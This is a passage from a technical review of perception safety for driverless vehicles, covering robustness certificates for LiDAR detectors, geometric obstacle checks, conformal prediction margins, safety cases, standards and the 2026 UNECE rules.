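with the sum taken over the object's points, allows yₒ to be 1 only if enough of its labels can fail together. Maximizing Σₒ yₒ then gives the most objects that one attack can hide. This is a derivation from the original program, not a published method.

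If the three clusters are pedestrians and the vehicle misses a pedestrian after 50 wrong labels, the answer is one, which is of limited use to a vehicle that has to avoid all three. If every pedestrian must stay detectable, an attacker succeeds by hiding any one of them, so accounting for a budget shared between pedestrians cannot strengthen the guarantee. Chiang and colleagues certified each object in a photograph separately, which loses nothing under this requirement.

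Accounting for the shared perturbation still helps within a single object, because the vehicle may not need every point to be labelled correctly. The developer can run the program for one pedestrian at a time and count only that person's points. Wide receptive fields limit the benefit, but the knapsack bound does not depend on them. If a pedestrian has 100 correctly labelled points with a radius of 2 cm each, making 50 of them wrong takes a total displacement of at least 14 cm.

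Massena and colleagues provide this kind of certificate for any chosen set of pixels. But their formula for keeping accuracy above a target appears to contain an error. To reduce accuracy below 90%, an attacker has to make just over 10% of the labels wrong, but the printed formula adds up the perturbation needed to change 90% of them. It would therefore overstate the certified radius for any target above 50%. Their formula for the share of an object that the network misses does not have this problem.

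They tested the missed share on endoscopy images, where the network has to find polyps. They could guarantee only that the network misses at most 61% of the polyp pixels for a perturbation length of 0.1, and at most 87% for 0.3. The result at 0.1 is much weaker than their pixel accuracy result on Cityscapes at the same length, although the datasets differ.

The same object constraint can cover false obstacles. The developer would treat each patch of road large enough to trigger braking as an object, and set mₒ to the number of wrong labels that would make the patch look like an obstacle. This count is cautious because a label that changes from "road" to "pavement" counts toward mₒ without creating an obstacle. A tighter version would need separate certificates against each dangerous label.

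## Geometric obstacle checks and statistical coverage guarantees

While a vehicle is driving, a robustness certificate can show that a detector's output is stable but not that it is correct. Two other kinds of guarantee are about the real objects. One comes from a simple geometric algorithm that separates obstacles from the road and whose behaviour can be derived using trigonometry. The other comes from conformal prediction, which uses a detector's past errors to enlarge its boxes so that they cover real objects at a chosen rate.

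### Separating obstacles from the road

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. The algorithm works through each vertical column of LiDAR returns from the bottom up and assumes that the lowest point is on the road. For each later point, it calculates the slope of the line from the point below. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and close to 90° on the rear of a car. When the slope changes by more than a threshold (10° in the tests), the algorithm labels that point and every higher point in the column as obstacle points. It then groups neighbouring obstacle points and draws a box around each group.

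Suppose a vertical obstacle of height h stands on a flat road at distance D. Let G be the distance of the last road return in front of it, and let H₁ and H₂ be the heights of the next two beams when they reach distance D. The algorithm detects the obstacle if and only if

h ≥ H₂, or H₁ ≤ h < H₂ and H₁/(D − G) > tan 10°.

Two returns are always enough because the line between them is vertical, but a single return is enough only if the slope up from the road is steep.

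For example, suppose a sensor is 2.18 m above the road, its beams are a third of a degree apart, and a box 20 cm high is 30 m away. If the last road return is at 28.5 m, the next beam hits the box at a height of 6 cm and the one after passes over it. The slope from the road return to the box return is only 2°, so the algorithm treats the box as road. If the last road return is at 29.7 m, the next beam hits the box at 15 cm, the slope is 27°, and the algorithm detects the box.

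The minimum detectable height therefore rises and falls with distance. Bansal and colleagues drew a straight line above all these values to get a rule of the form h ≥ aD + b. For the roof sensor in the Waymo dataset, the required height stayed below 50 cm at all distances up to 75 m. They also extended the analysis to sloping obstacles, sloping roads and obstacles with a gap underneath.

The check tolerates ordinary measurement error well because each decision uses only a few points, whereas smoothing must cover the combined error of the whole scan. Two neighbouring returns on the rear of a car 30 m away differ in height by about 17 cm. If range errors of 2 cm shift one forwards and the other back, the line between them still has a slope of about 77°. The slope must then change by at least 38° at one of the two points, which is far above the threshold.

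### When the geometric guarantee applies

The theorem depends on three conditions:

- Every beam that meets a solid surface within range returns a recorded echo from the first surface it hits.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it. At 75 m, neighbouring columns of the Waymo sensor are about 18 cm apart, so a thin pole can fall between them.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. For the Waymo roof sensor, the nearest road return is 6.7 m away, so closer obstacles need another sensor.

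Fog, smoke, rain and very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can break the first condition. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule of thumb that haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. Dense fog would then reduce a 75 m range to 75 cm. The nearest road return is farther away than that, so the guarantee would cover nothing.

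An attacker who deletes returns also breaks the first condition, and no geometric check can find an object that has lost all its points. But this check needs fewer points than a vote among detectors. The rear of a car at 60 m returns about 36 points, in 9 columns of 4. If the software skips missing echoes, at least one column keeps two or more points until the attacker has deleted 27. A vote that needs 10 points per group would have three groups and tolerate one deletion. This estimate assumes that the later grouping and noise filtering keep an obstacle with only two points. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it covers only the separation of obstacles from the road.

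Bansal and colleagues tested the complete algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo. A detection had to cover at least 75% of the object's near side and could overestimate its distance by at most 10 cm plus 5% (2.1 m at 40 m). Of 7,565 labelled objects that posed a collision risk, 7,402 (97.8%) passed an automatic comparison. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. The remaining 10 were all of one vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes, and the researchers counted them as detected. Their reported total of zero missed obstacles therefore depends on their own judgement of these 163 cases. The test did not count false alarms.

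The algorithm finds obstacles without identifying them. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is enough to avoid a collision, since the vehicle only needs to know which areas are occupied. That is true for an obstacle that stays still, but predicting whether something will move into the road is much harder without knowing whether it is a pedestrian or a bin.

### Braking for obstacles the network missed

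*Perception Simplex* puts this check alongside an ordinary driving system. The neural networks drive the vehicle, while the geometric algorithm checks for obstacles they have missed. If the vehicle could hit one before stopping, the safety software applies the brakes.

The guarantee holds only below a maximum speed. If D is the distance at which detection is certain, less a safety margin, a is the braking deceleration and L is the delay before braking, the limit is

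v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

The paper prints the final term inside the square root, where its units do not match the others. Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for obstacles at least 75 cm high, a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 10 ms. This implies that the simulated 32-beam sensor guaranteed detection only within about 21 m.

The 2,400 simulations used starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s and a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead. In a third of the runs, the obstacle was removed from the network's output. Below the speed limit, the outcomes in these runs matched those of a vehicle that braked from the start. Above it, more runs ended in a collision.

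But the assumed delay of 10 ms is too short. In the researchers' timing tests, the safety software took about 8 ms on average, but the worst cases for its two parts add up to 48 ms. Using 48 ms lowers the maximum speed only slightly, to 17.4 m/s. A more serious restriction is that the proof covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. Stopping from the maximum speed takes about 2.4 seconds, and in that time a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s could move 3.3 m into the vehicle's path.

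Braking for every nearby obstacle also makes the vehicle hard to use. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) placed an undetected obstacle in a neighbouring lane. With the original safety system, the vehicle completed only one of ten runs. With a new version that uses the network's lane detection to distinguish obstacles in the vehicle's own lane from those beside it, the vehicle completed seven, without collisions. The new version releases the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane instead of making an emergency stop.

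The guarantee then depends on correct lane detection. The researchers argue that this is acceptable because lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection, and a vehicle that misjudges its lane is unsafe anyway. But in their test, the same network produced both outputs, so one altered scan might cause both to fail. They acknowledge that a crash is then more likely than with the original system.

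*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the detection conditions to air taxis, where two consecutive returns from an obstacle again guarantee detection if similar constraints hold.

### Calibrating a safety margin

Conformal prediction treats the detector as a black box. A developer runs it on labelled examples kept out of training and measures the error for each object. A suitable error is the smallest margin that, added to every side of the predicted box, makes it contain the labelled one. The developer sorts the n errors and uses the kth smallest as the margin for all later boxes, where

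k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and 1 − α is the desired coverage. With 99 errors and 90% coverage, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 35 cm, the detector adds 35 cm to each side of every box, and a car's box grows from 4.5 by 1.8 m to 5.2 by 2.5 m.

The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. Adding the new object's error to the other 99 makes 100. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the margin is large enough.

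In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) use a more general rule that also works for partial failures, such as the share of objects missed. They assume the worst possible result for the new example and require the average loss over all 100 examples to stay within the limit. When every failure is complete, this allows nine failures among the 99 calibration examples, which again selects the 90th smallest error. Their theorem also shows that this safety margin is not much larger than necessary. With 99 examples and continuous losses, the expected failure rate is between 8% and 10%.

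Guaranteeing higher coverage requires more calibration data. With 99 calibration errors, a 99% guarantee requires using the largest error as the bound, and a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 errors. The stated coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. For a 90% target, the true coverage varies between sets of 99 errors with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

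### From image boxes to LiDAR boxes

Recent methods for 2D boxes differ mainly in how they measure and divide the error. *TriCCOT* (2026), which detects objects in space, calculates a separate correction for each side of the box, which can also correct a systematic bias, such as boxes that are always too far left. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) divides the error allowance among the four coordinates. For 90% coverage of the whole box, each coordinate then needs 97.5% coverage, which means using the 98th smallest of 99 errors instead of the 90th.

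Dividing the allowed miss rate among the seven numbers of a LiDAR box would mean setting each number's margin to the largest of its 99 calibration errors. A single margin for the whole box avoids this and can also cover errors in heading. For example, if a car's box has the right centre and size but is turned by 5°, it must be extended by about 19 cm on each long side to contain the car. The calibration proof is the same as for an image because it uses only the sizes of the errors.

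Choosing examples from LiDAR recordings requires care. At 10 scans a second, 99 consecutive scans of one parked car are nearly the same example repeated 99 times. A developer could instead take each example from a different drive, provided the vehicle will later operate in conditions similar to those drives.

### What coverage leaves out

Adding a margin to predicted boxes does not help with objects that have no predicted box. Many methods pair predicted boxes with labelled ones, usually by IoU, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes. If unpaired objects contribute no error, the guarantee does not include them. For example, if a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians, 90% coverage means that the enlarged boxes contain about 72 of the 100.

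Andéol and colleagues address missed objects by calibrating the confidence threshold before the margin. They also replace each class label with a set of possible classes. But their theorem requires the loss to fall to zero at the most cautious setting. If the loss only checks that there are enough boxes, keeping every candidate box can meet this requirement, even though the boxes may be in the wrong places. If the loss requires a box near each object, an object with no nearby candidate would violate the requirement.

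Average coverage can also hide poor results for a small group. If 90% of objects are cars and 10% are pedestrians, coverage of 95% for cars and 45% for pedestrians gives 90% overall. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* describes calibrating each class separately. Since the detector may have the class wrong, the method can also predict a set of possible classes and use the largest margin among them. Calibration should also be separated by distance because far objects have fewer points and larger errors, but each combination of class and distance needs its own calibration data.

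An attack breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. If the margin is 35 cm and an attacker can shift every box by 1 m, coverage could fall to zero. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection* notes that variants of conformal prediction exist for adversarial perturbations and for changes in the data.

To account for attacks, the developer can use a robustness certificate to find, for each calibration object, an upper limit on the error under every allowed perturbation. The developer then sorts these limits instead of the ordinary errors. By the same argument about ranks, the 90th smallest limit gives a margin that covers a new object with at least 90% probability, even if an attacker chooses the allowed perturbation. Up to nine of the 99 objects can lack a certificate, since the developer can count their errors as infinite.

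This moves certification to the calibration stage, so the vehicle does not have to certify each new scan. With bound propagation, the vehicle could run the original network and add the margin. With smoothing, it would still have to run the smoothed detector, and the calibration would have to allow for sampling error.

The table compares the three guarantees. The smoothing time is the earlier estimate for 2,000 runs of PointPillars. The geometric check time is a figure Bansal and colleagues cite for a scan of 169,600 points on one core of an embedded processor.

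| Guarantee | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Cost on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness certificate | A stated property of the output for one scan, under every allowed perturbation | The real change is within the perturbation set | About 32 s per scan with median smoothing; no extra cost if bound propagation is used only before deployment |
| Geometric check | Separation from the road of any obstacle above a minimum height, without its class | Beams hit the obstacle and the road in front of it, and every echo returns | About 40 ms per scan |
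| Conformal margin | Boxes that contain a chosen share of objects on average, usually only those detected | Calibration and road data are exchangeable, with no attack | A few additions per box |

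## What an autonomous vehicle safety case would require

Before a driverless vehicle goes on the road, its manufacturer has to show that it is safe enough. The manufacturer does this with a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim might be that the vehicle does not hit stationary cars in its lane. The manufacturer divides this claim into smaller ones, for example that the LiDAR detector finds such cars in time and that the brakes respond within a stated delay, and argues that together they are enough to support the top claim. Evidence such as test results supports each of the smallest claims. A robustness certificate could be part of the evidence about the detector, but only if the argument connects the certified property to the vehicle's behaviour.

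### A safety case for pedestrian detection

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine learning part of SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system. When radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects images that do not resemble the training data.

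The researchers followed the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, model requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Together they produce 34 items of evidence and documentation.

The SMIRK safety case starts from the requirement that the car brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The car can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for no reason. Borg and colleagues judged that the driver could usually make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but could do nothing about an unexpected emergency stop. A driverless vehicle has no driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian, so its safety case needs stronger evidence than SMIRK's that the system will not miss objects.

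The researchers turned the requirement into numerical limits for the pedestrian detector, including these:

- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
- It produces at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m.
- It locates pedestrians within 80 m to within 50 cm.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, recorded at 10 images a second, it misses a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image.

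The 80 m range fits the four-second trigger, because a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h covers 78 m in that time.

The limit on sequences is stricter than the 7% miss rate. If a detector missed 7% of images independently, 4.2% of the sequences would contain two or more misses, over four times the share allowed. If it always missed the same pedestrians, it would miss them in every image in 7% of the sequences. A single-image miss rate therefore does not show whether a detector is good enough for braking.

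Borg and colleagues kept the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system may drive, as simple as possible: clear daylight, a rural road, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They still generated 4,928 pedestrian scenarios to train and test the network. They relied on testing alone because they considered it much more mature than formal verification for networks of this kind.

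Under AMLAS, developers must verify every safety requirement by testing, formal verification or both. If they use a formal proof, they must also justify why the proved property adequately represents the safety requirement in the intended environment. The published LiDAR certificates do not yet include this justification.

### What the standards cover

Four published standards and specifications apply to different parts of the problem.

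| Document | Edition | Main subject | What it asks of perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Hardware and software developed to an integrity level that reflects the severity, exposure and controllability of each hazard |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Functions that work as designed but perform inadequately, and foreseeable misuse | A search for conditions that trigger errors, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
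| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Errors in AI components | Safety requirements for the model and its data, supported by an assurance argument |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | Autonomous products that operate without a human driver | A safety case that covers perception and machine learning, without fixed pass marks |

ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken laser, while ISO 21448 covers cases where a working detector misses a dark car. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on the detector's neural network. None of these documents requires a robustness certificate.

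ISO 21448 explicitly excludes deliberate attacks, as Borg and colleagues note. A certificate of robustness to attacks therefore belongs in a cybersecurity argument, under a standard such as ISO/SAE 21434. It can also support an ISO 21448 argument if its perturbation set includes the sensor's ordinary errors.

### The UN rules of 2026

International regulators have also made the safety case their main tool. On 24 June 2026, a vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

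The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum voted on identical rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 treaty recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

The vote did not bring the rules into force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the 1958 parties six months to object to the draft, known as UN Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it becomes binding at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an estimate of roughly one month, which does not fit this timetable. Under the 1998 treaty, each country decides whether and how to put the rules into national law. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis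 of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text itself.

The draft required a safety case, an audited safety management system, credible simulations and monitoring after deployment. It required that driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" and that the system detect relevant objects, but set no numerical performance limits. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations. The adopted rules require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, according to UN News. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles has also written guidance on structuring a safety case, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for the forum's November 2026 session.

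EU rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, set performance requirements and tests, and also require documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. A manufacturer may therefore offer robustness certificates as evidence, but must derive the perception requirement they support.

### From a stationary car to a detection distance

The claim that a vehicle does not hit a stationary car ahead leads to a requirement of this kind. Suppose the vehicle travels at speed v, brakes with deceleration a, and needs a delay L between recording a scan and full braking. It should stop with a gap g to spare, and the detector may place the car too far away by up to e. If the detector misses the car in m scans, recorded at intervals of T, the distance D at which the car first becomes detectable must satisfy

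D ≥ v(L + mT) + v²/(2a) + g + e.

The table uses illustrative values: a deceleration of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.5 s, a gap of 2 m, a distance error of 1 m and 10 scans a second. The point counts are for the rear of a car scanned by the Velodyne HDL-64E. The last column assumes the car becomes detectable at 60 m.

| Speed | Braking distance | Travelled during the delay | Detection needed by | Points on the car | Missed scans allowed |
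|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.8 m | 4.2 m | 13 m | 800 | 56 |
| 50 km/h | 16.1 m | 6.9 m | 26 m | 200 | 24 |
| 70 km/h | 31.5 m | 9.7 m | 44 m | 70 | 8 |
| 100 km/h | 64.3 m | 13.9 m | 81 m | 20 | Cannot stop in time |

At 100 km/h, the vehicle would have to detect the car beyond the 70.4 m range of PointPillars. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s², a vehicle at 70 km/h needs the full 60 m, which leaves no margin for even one missed scan. Huang and colleagues' certified range ends at 15 m, which would be enough for about 34 km/h on a dry road.

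Errors beyond the margins have serious consequences because a braking vehicle loses much of its speed in the last few metres. A vehicle that starts braking 1 m too late hits the car at about 12 km/h, whatever its initial speed. At 50 km/h, one missed scan beyond the margin delays braking by 1.4 m, so the vehicle hits the car at about 15 km/h.

The perception system of a vehicle limited to 50 km/h on dry roads must therefore confirm a stationary car in its lane before the gap closes to 26 m, and must not overestimate the distance to the car's near end by more than 1 m. A certificate should limit this overestimate directly, which an IoU limit does not do, and should set a separate limit on underestimates.

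### A perturbation set based on sensor data

Many certificates use a perturbation size that the method can handle. A safety case needs one that contains the errors of the actual sensor.

Manufacturers' specifications are only a starting point. Pham and colleagues cite a range accuracy of 3 cm for the Ouster OS2 and 5 cm for the HDL-64E, but they limited their own shifts to 2 cm even though their test data came from the HDL-64E. It also matters whether a stated accuracy is a hard limit or a typical error. If 2 cm is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, about a third of the points have larger errors. To cover every point in 99% of scans of 120,000 points, the limit for each point would have to be almost 11 cm.

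Some errors affect many points in the same way. At 50 km/h, the vehicle moves 1.4 m during a 0.1-second sweep, so the software has to correct the position of each point. If the measured speed is wrong by 1%, this correction can be off by up to 1.4 cm.

A perturbation set that only allows points to move also leaves out lost echoes. To represent a change from a white car to a black one, Pham and colleagues removed 60% of the object's points. This would reduce the 70 points on the car at 44 m to 28. They took the 60% figure from an earlier study because they could not find measurements for specific colours and materials.

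A developer could measure these errors by recording cars of different colours at known distances, in each kind of weather in the operating domain. They would use part of the data to define the perturbation set and the rest to check how often real errors fall outside it. The certificate does not apply to scans with errors outside the set, so the safety case would need other evidence for them.

### Certificates over time

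A detector certificate usually covers one scan, but a vehicle brakes for objects that its tracker has followed over several scans. Even with a good detection rate, the tracker can fail to confirm an object. For example, if the tracker confirms a car only after three detections in a row, it will never confirm one that the detector repeatedly finds in two scans and misses in the third, even though the detection rate is 67%.

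Certificates are easier to combine across scans than miss rates. If three consecutive scans each have a deterministic certificate, the detector finds the car in all three, even if the errors in the scans are correlated. A developer can't calculate how often three misses occur together from a 7% miss rate without also knowing how the misses are correlated. If the certificates are probabilistic and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is at most 0.3%.

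The developer may also not need to certify every scan. At 50 km/h, the vehicle records about 24 scans while the distance to the car falls from 60 to 26 m. Three certified scans in a row would be enough if the tracker matches the three boxes to the same car and then keeps that car in its list. The developer would have to prove both separately.

Position errors also affect the car's estimated speed. If each box can be 20 cm off in either direction, a stationary car can appear to move 40 cm between two scans, an apparent speed of 4 m/s (14 km/h). A planner relying on this estimate would brake too late. Comparing scans a second apart reduces the possible error to 0.4 m/s but takes more time. Pham and colleagues found that the methods they tested for predicting the movement of other road users were robust to most small detection errors, but that some very small errors still changed the predicted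 paths considerably.

### What 62 successes prove

A developer can certify only a sample of recorded scenes, so the results leave some uncertainty about other scenes. If all n independent scenes pass, the highest failure rate still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 62 scenes, this is 4.7%. A vehicle that came up behind ten stationary cars a day could still fail about once every two days. The table shows how many scenes a developer would need for stronger claims.

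| Failure rate to rule out | Scenes needed if all pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With one failure, ruling out a rate of 1% would take 473 scenes instead of 299.

The calculation assumes that the scenes are independent and come from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Huang and colleagues' 62 scenes are variations of 15 places in one simulated town. If only the 15 places count as independent, a perfect result rules out failure rates above 18%, and only for similar towns. Each certificate also has a stated confidence of 95%, so about three of the 62 could be false on average.

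The sample has to cover the whole operating domain. AMLAS calls for evidence on every relevant kind of variation and on their combinations. Even for SMIRK's simple domain, Borg and colleagues counted 2,430 combinations of car speed and pedestrian appearance, position, speed and direction. They reduced these to 25 test scenarios in which every pair of values appears at least once. These scenarios can reveal problems that involve two factors, but may miss one that involves three, such as a failure that occurs only when a child crosses diagonally in front of a fast car.

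Borg and colleagues also reported separate results for children, distant pedestrians and other groups. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% for each group would require 299 scenes per group. If each scene took 2.7 hours, as estimated for COMMIT at the speed of PointPillars, the scenes for one group would take about 34 days on a single processor.

If a vehicle certifies 10 scans a second while driving, an error allowance of 0.001 per scan permits up to 36 false certificates an hour on average. This allowance is too large for a safety case that relies on every certificate, even though a false certificate results in a missed car only if a harmful perturbation also occurs.

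As with SegCertify, allowing fewer false certificates takes little extra sampling. If certification requires showing that a smoothed classifier's label has a probability above 90%, and all the noisy runs agree, lowering the limit to one false certificate per 10,000 hours raises the number of runs from 66 to 187.

### The software in the vehicle

A certificate applies to a particular network and the code around it. The version in a vehicle may store its weights at lower precision, run on a different processor or drop points from full pillars in a different order. Any of these changes can alter the output, so a proof for the research version may not hold for the vehicle's version. For example, if a certified score stays only 0.01 above the detection threshold and these changes can shift scores by 0.02, the certificate no longer guarantees a detection.

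AMLAS requires evidence that any other platform used for testing is representative of the one in the vehicle, and that the assumptions behind a formal model are valid. For a detector, this means certifying the deployed weights together with the code that prepares the points, selects the boxes and tracks them. A certificate for a smoothed detector applies only if the vehicle runs the smoothed version.

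Several published certification methods contain errors in their proofs, formulas or pseudocode, so independent engineers should check both the proof and the software that implements it. They should also attack certified scans to test whether the guarantees hold. AMLAS already calls for verification that is sufficiently independent of development. After each update to the network, the developer would have to repeat the certification or prove that the old results still apply.

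### Do local certificates matter on unfamiliar roads?

The main objection to certificates is that each one covers only small changes to one recorded scan. AMLAS gives the example of an image whose classification stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06. This is little evidence of how the network performs in rain. The same is true of LiDAR, where rain can remove echoes and add false ones metres in front of a car. A certificate for 2 cm shifts covers neither change.

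A developer could answer part of this objection by including lost echoes and false points in the perturbation set, at rates measured in rain. But each certificate would still cover only one street with one arrangement of cars. The certificates would not show that the detector recognizes an overturned lorry if no certified scan contained one.

Some proofs do cover a whole range of situations. AMLAS cites a proof that a neural network for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, gives consistent advice across entire regions of its inputs. That network receives a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, but a LiDAR scan of 120,000 points has 360,000 coordinates, and nobody has a formula for which possible scans contain a car.

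The opposing view is that a test result means little unless the detector is stable. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues call stability under plausible perturbations a minimal requirement for confidence in a detector. Pham and colleagues' tests showed that ordinary sensor errors can change how many obstacles a detector finds, so it might find a car in one scan of a street and miss it in the next. With a certificate, a successful test result also holds for every reading in the perturbation set.

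Testing alone cannot provide this assurance. Suppose random noise makes a detector miss a car in one of every million noisy versions of a scan. A tester would need to run about three million versions to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure, which would take PointPillars over 13 hours for one scan. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to The Korea Herald. If each vehicle took 10 scans a second, together they would encounter a one-in-a-million failure 288 times an hour.

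However, failures this brief would rarely cause a collision. At 50 km/h, the vehicle in the earlier example can miss the car in 24 scans and still stop. If the noise in each scan is independent, ordinary testing and tracking already protect well, and a certificate adds little.

Certificates matter more when an error persists from scan to scan, because waiting for another scan does not help. A misaligned sensor can cause such an error, but only six numbers describe its shift and rotation, so a tester can also try many closely spaced values. Dirt on the sensor window or an attacker who moves many points can produce far more patterns than anyone could test. Proofs are most useful for these high-dimensional perturbations, which are also the hardest to certify in a full scan.

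Even perfect certificates would not reduce the number of scenes a developer has to examine. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 independent scenes, whether each has a certificate or an ordinary test result. Certificates would make each scene stronger evidence, but the developer would still need data from new roads, conformal calibration and monitoring after deployment to show how well the results carry over to other scenes.
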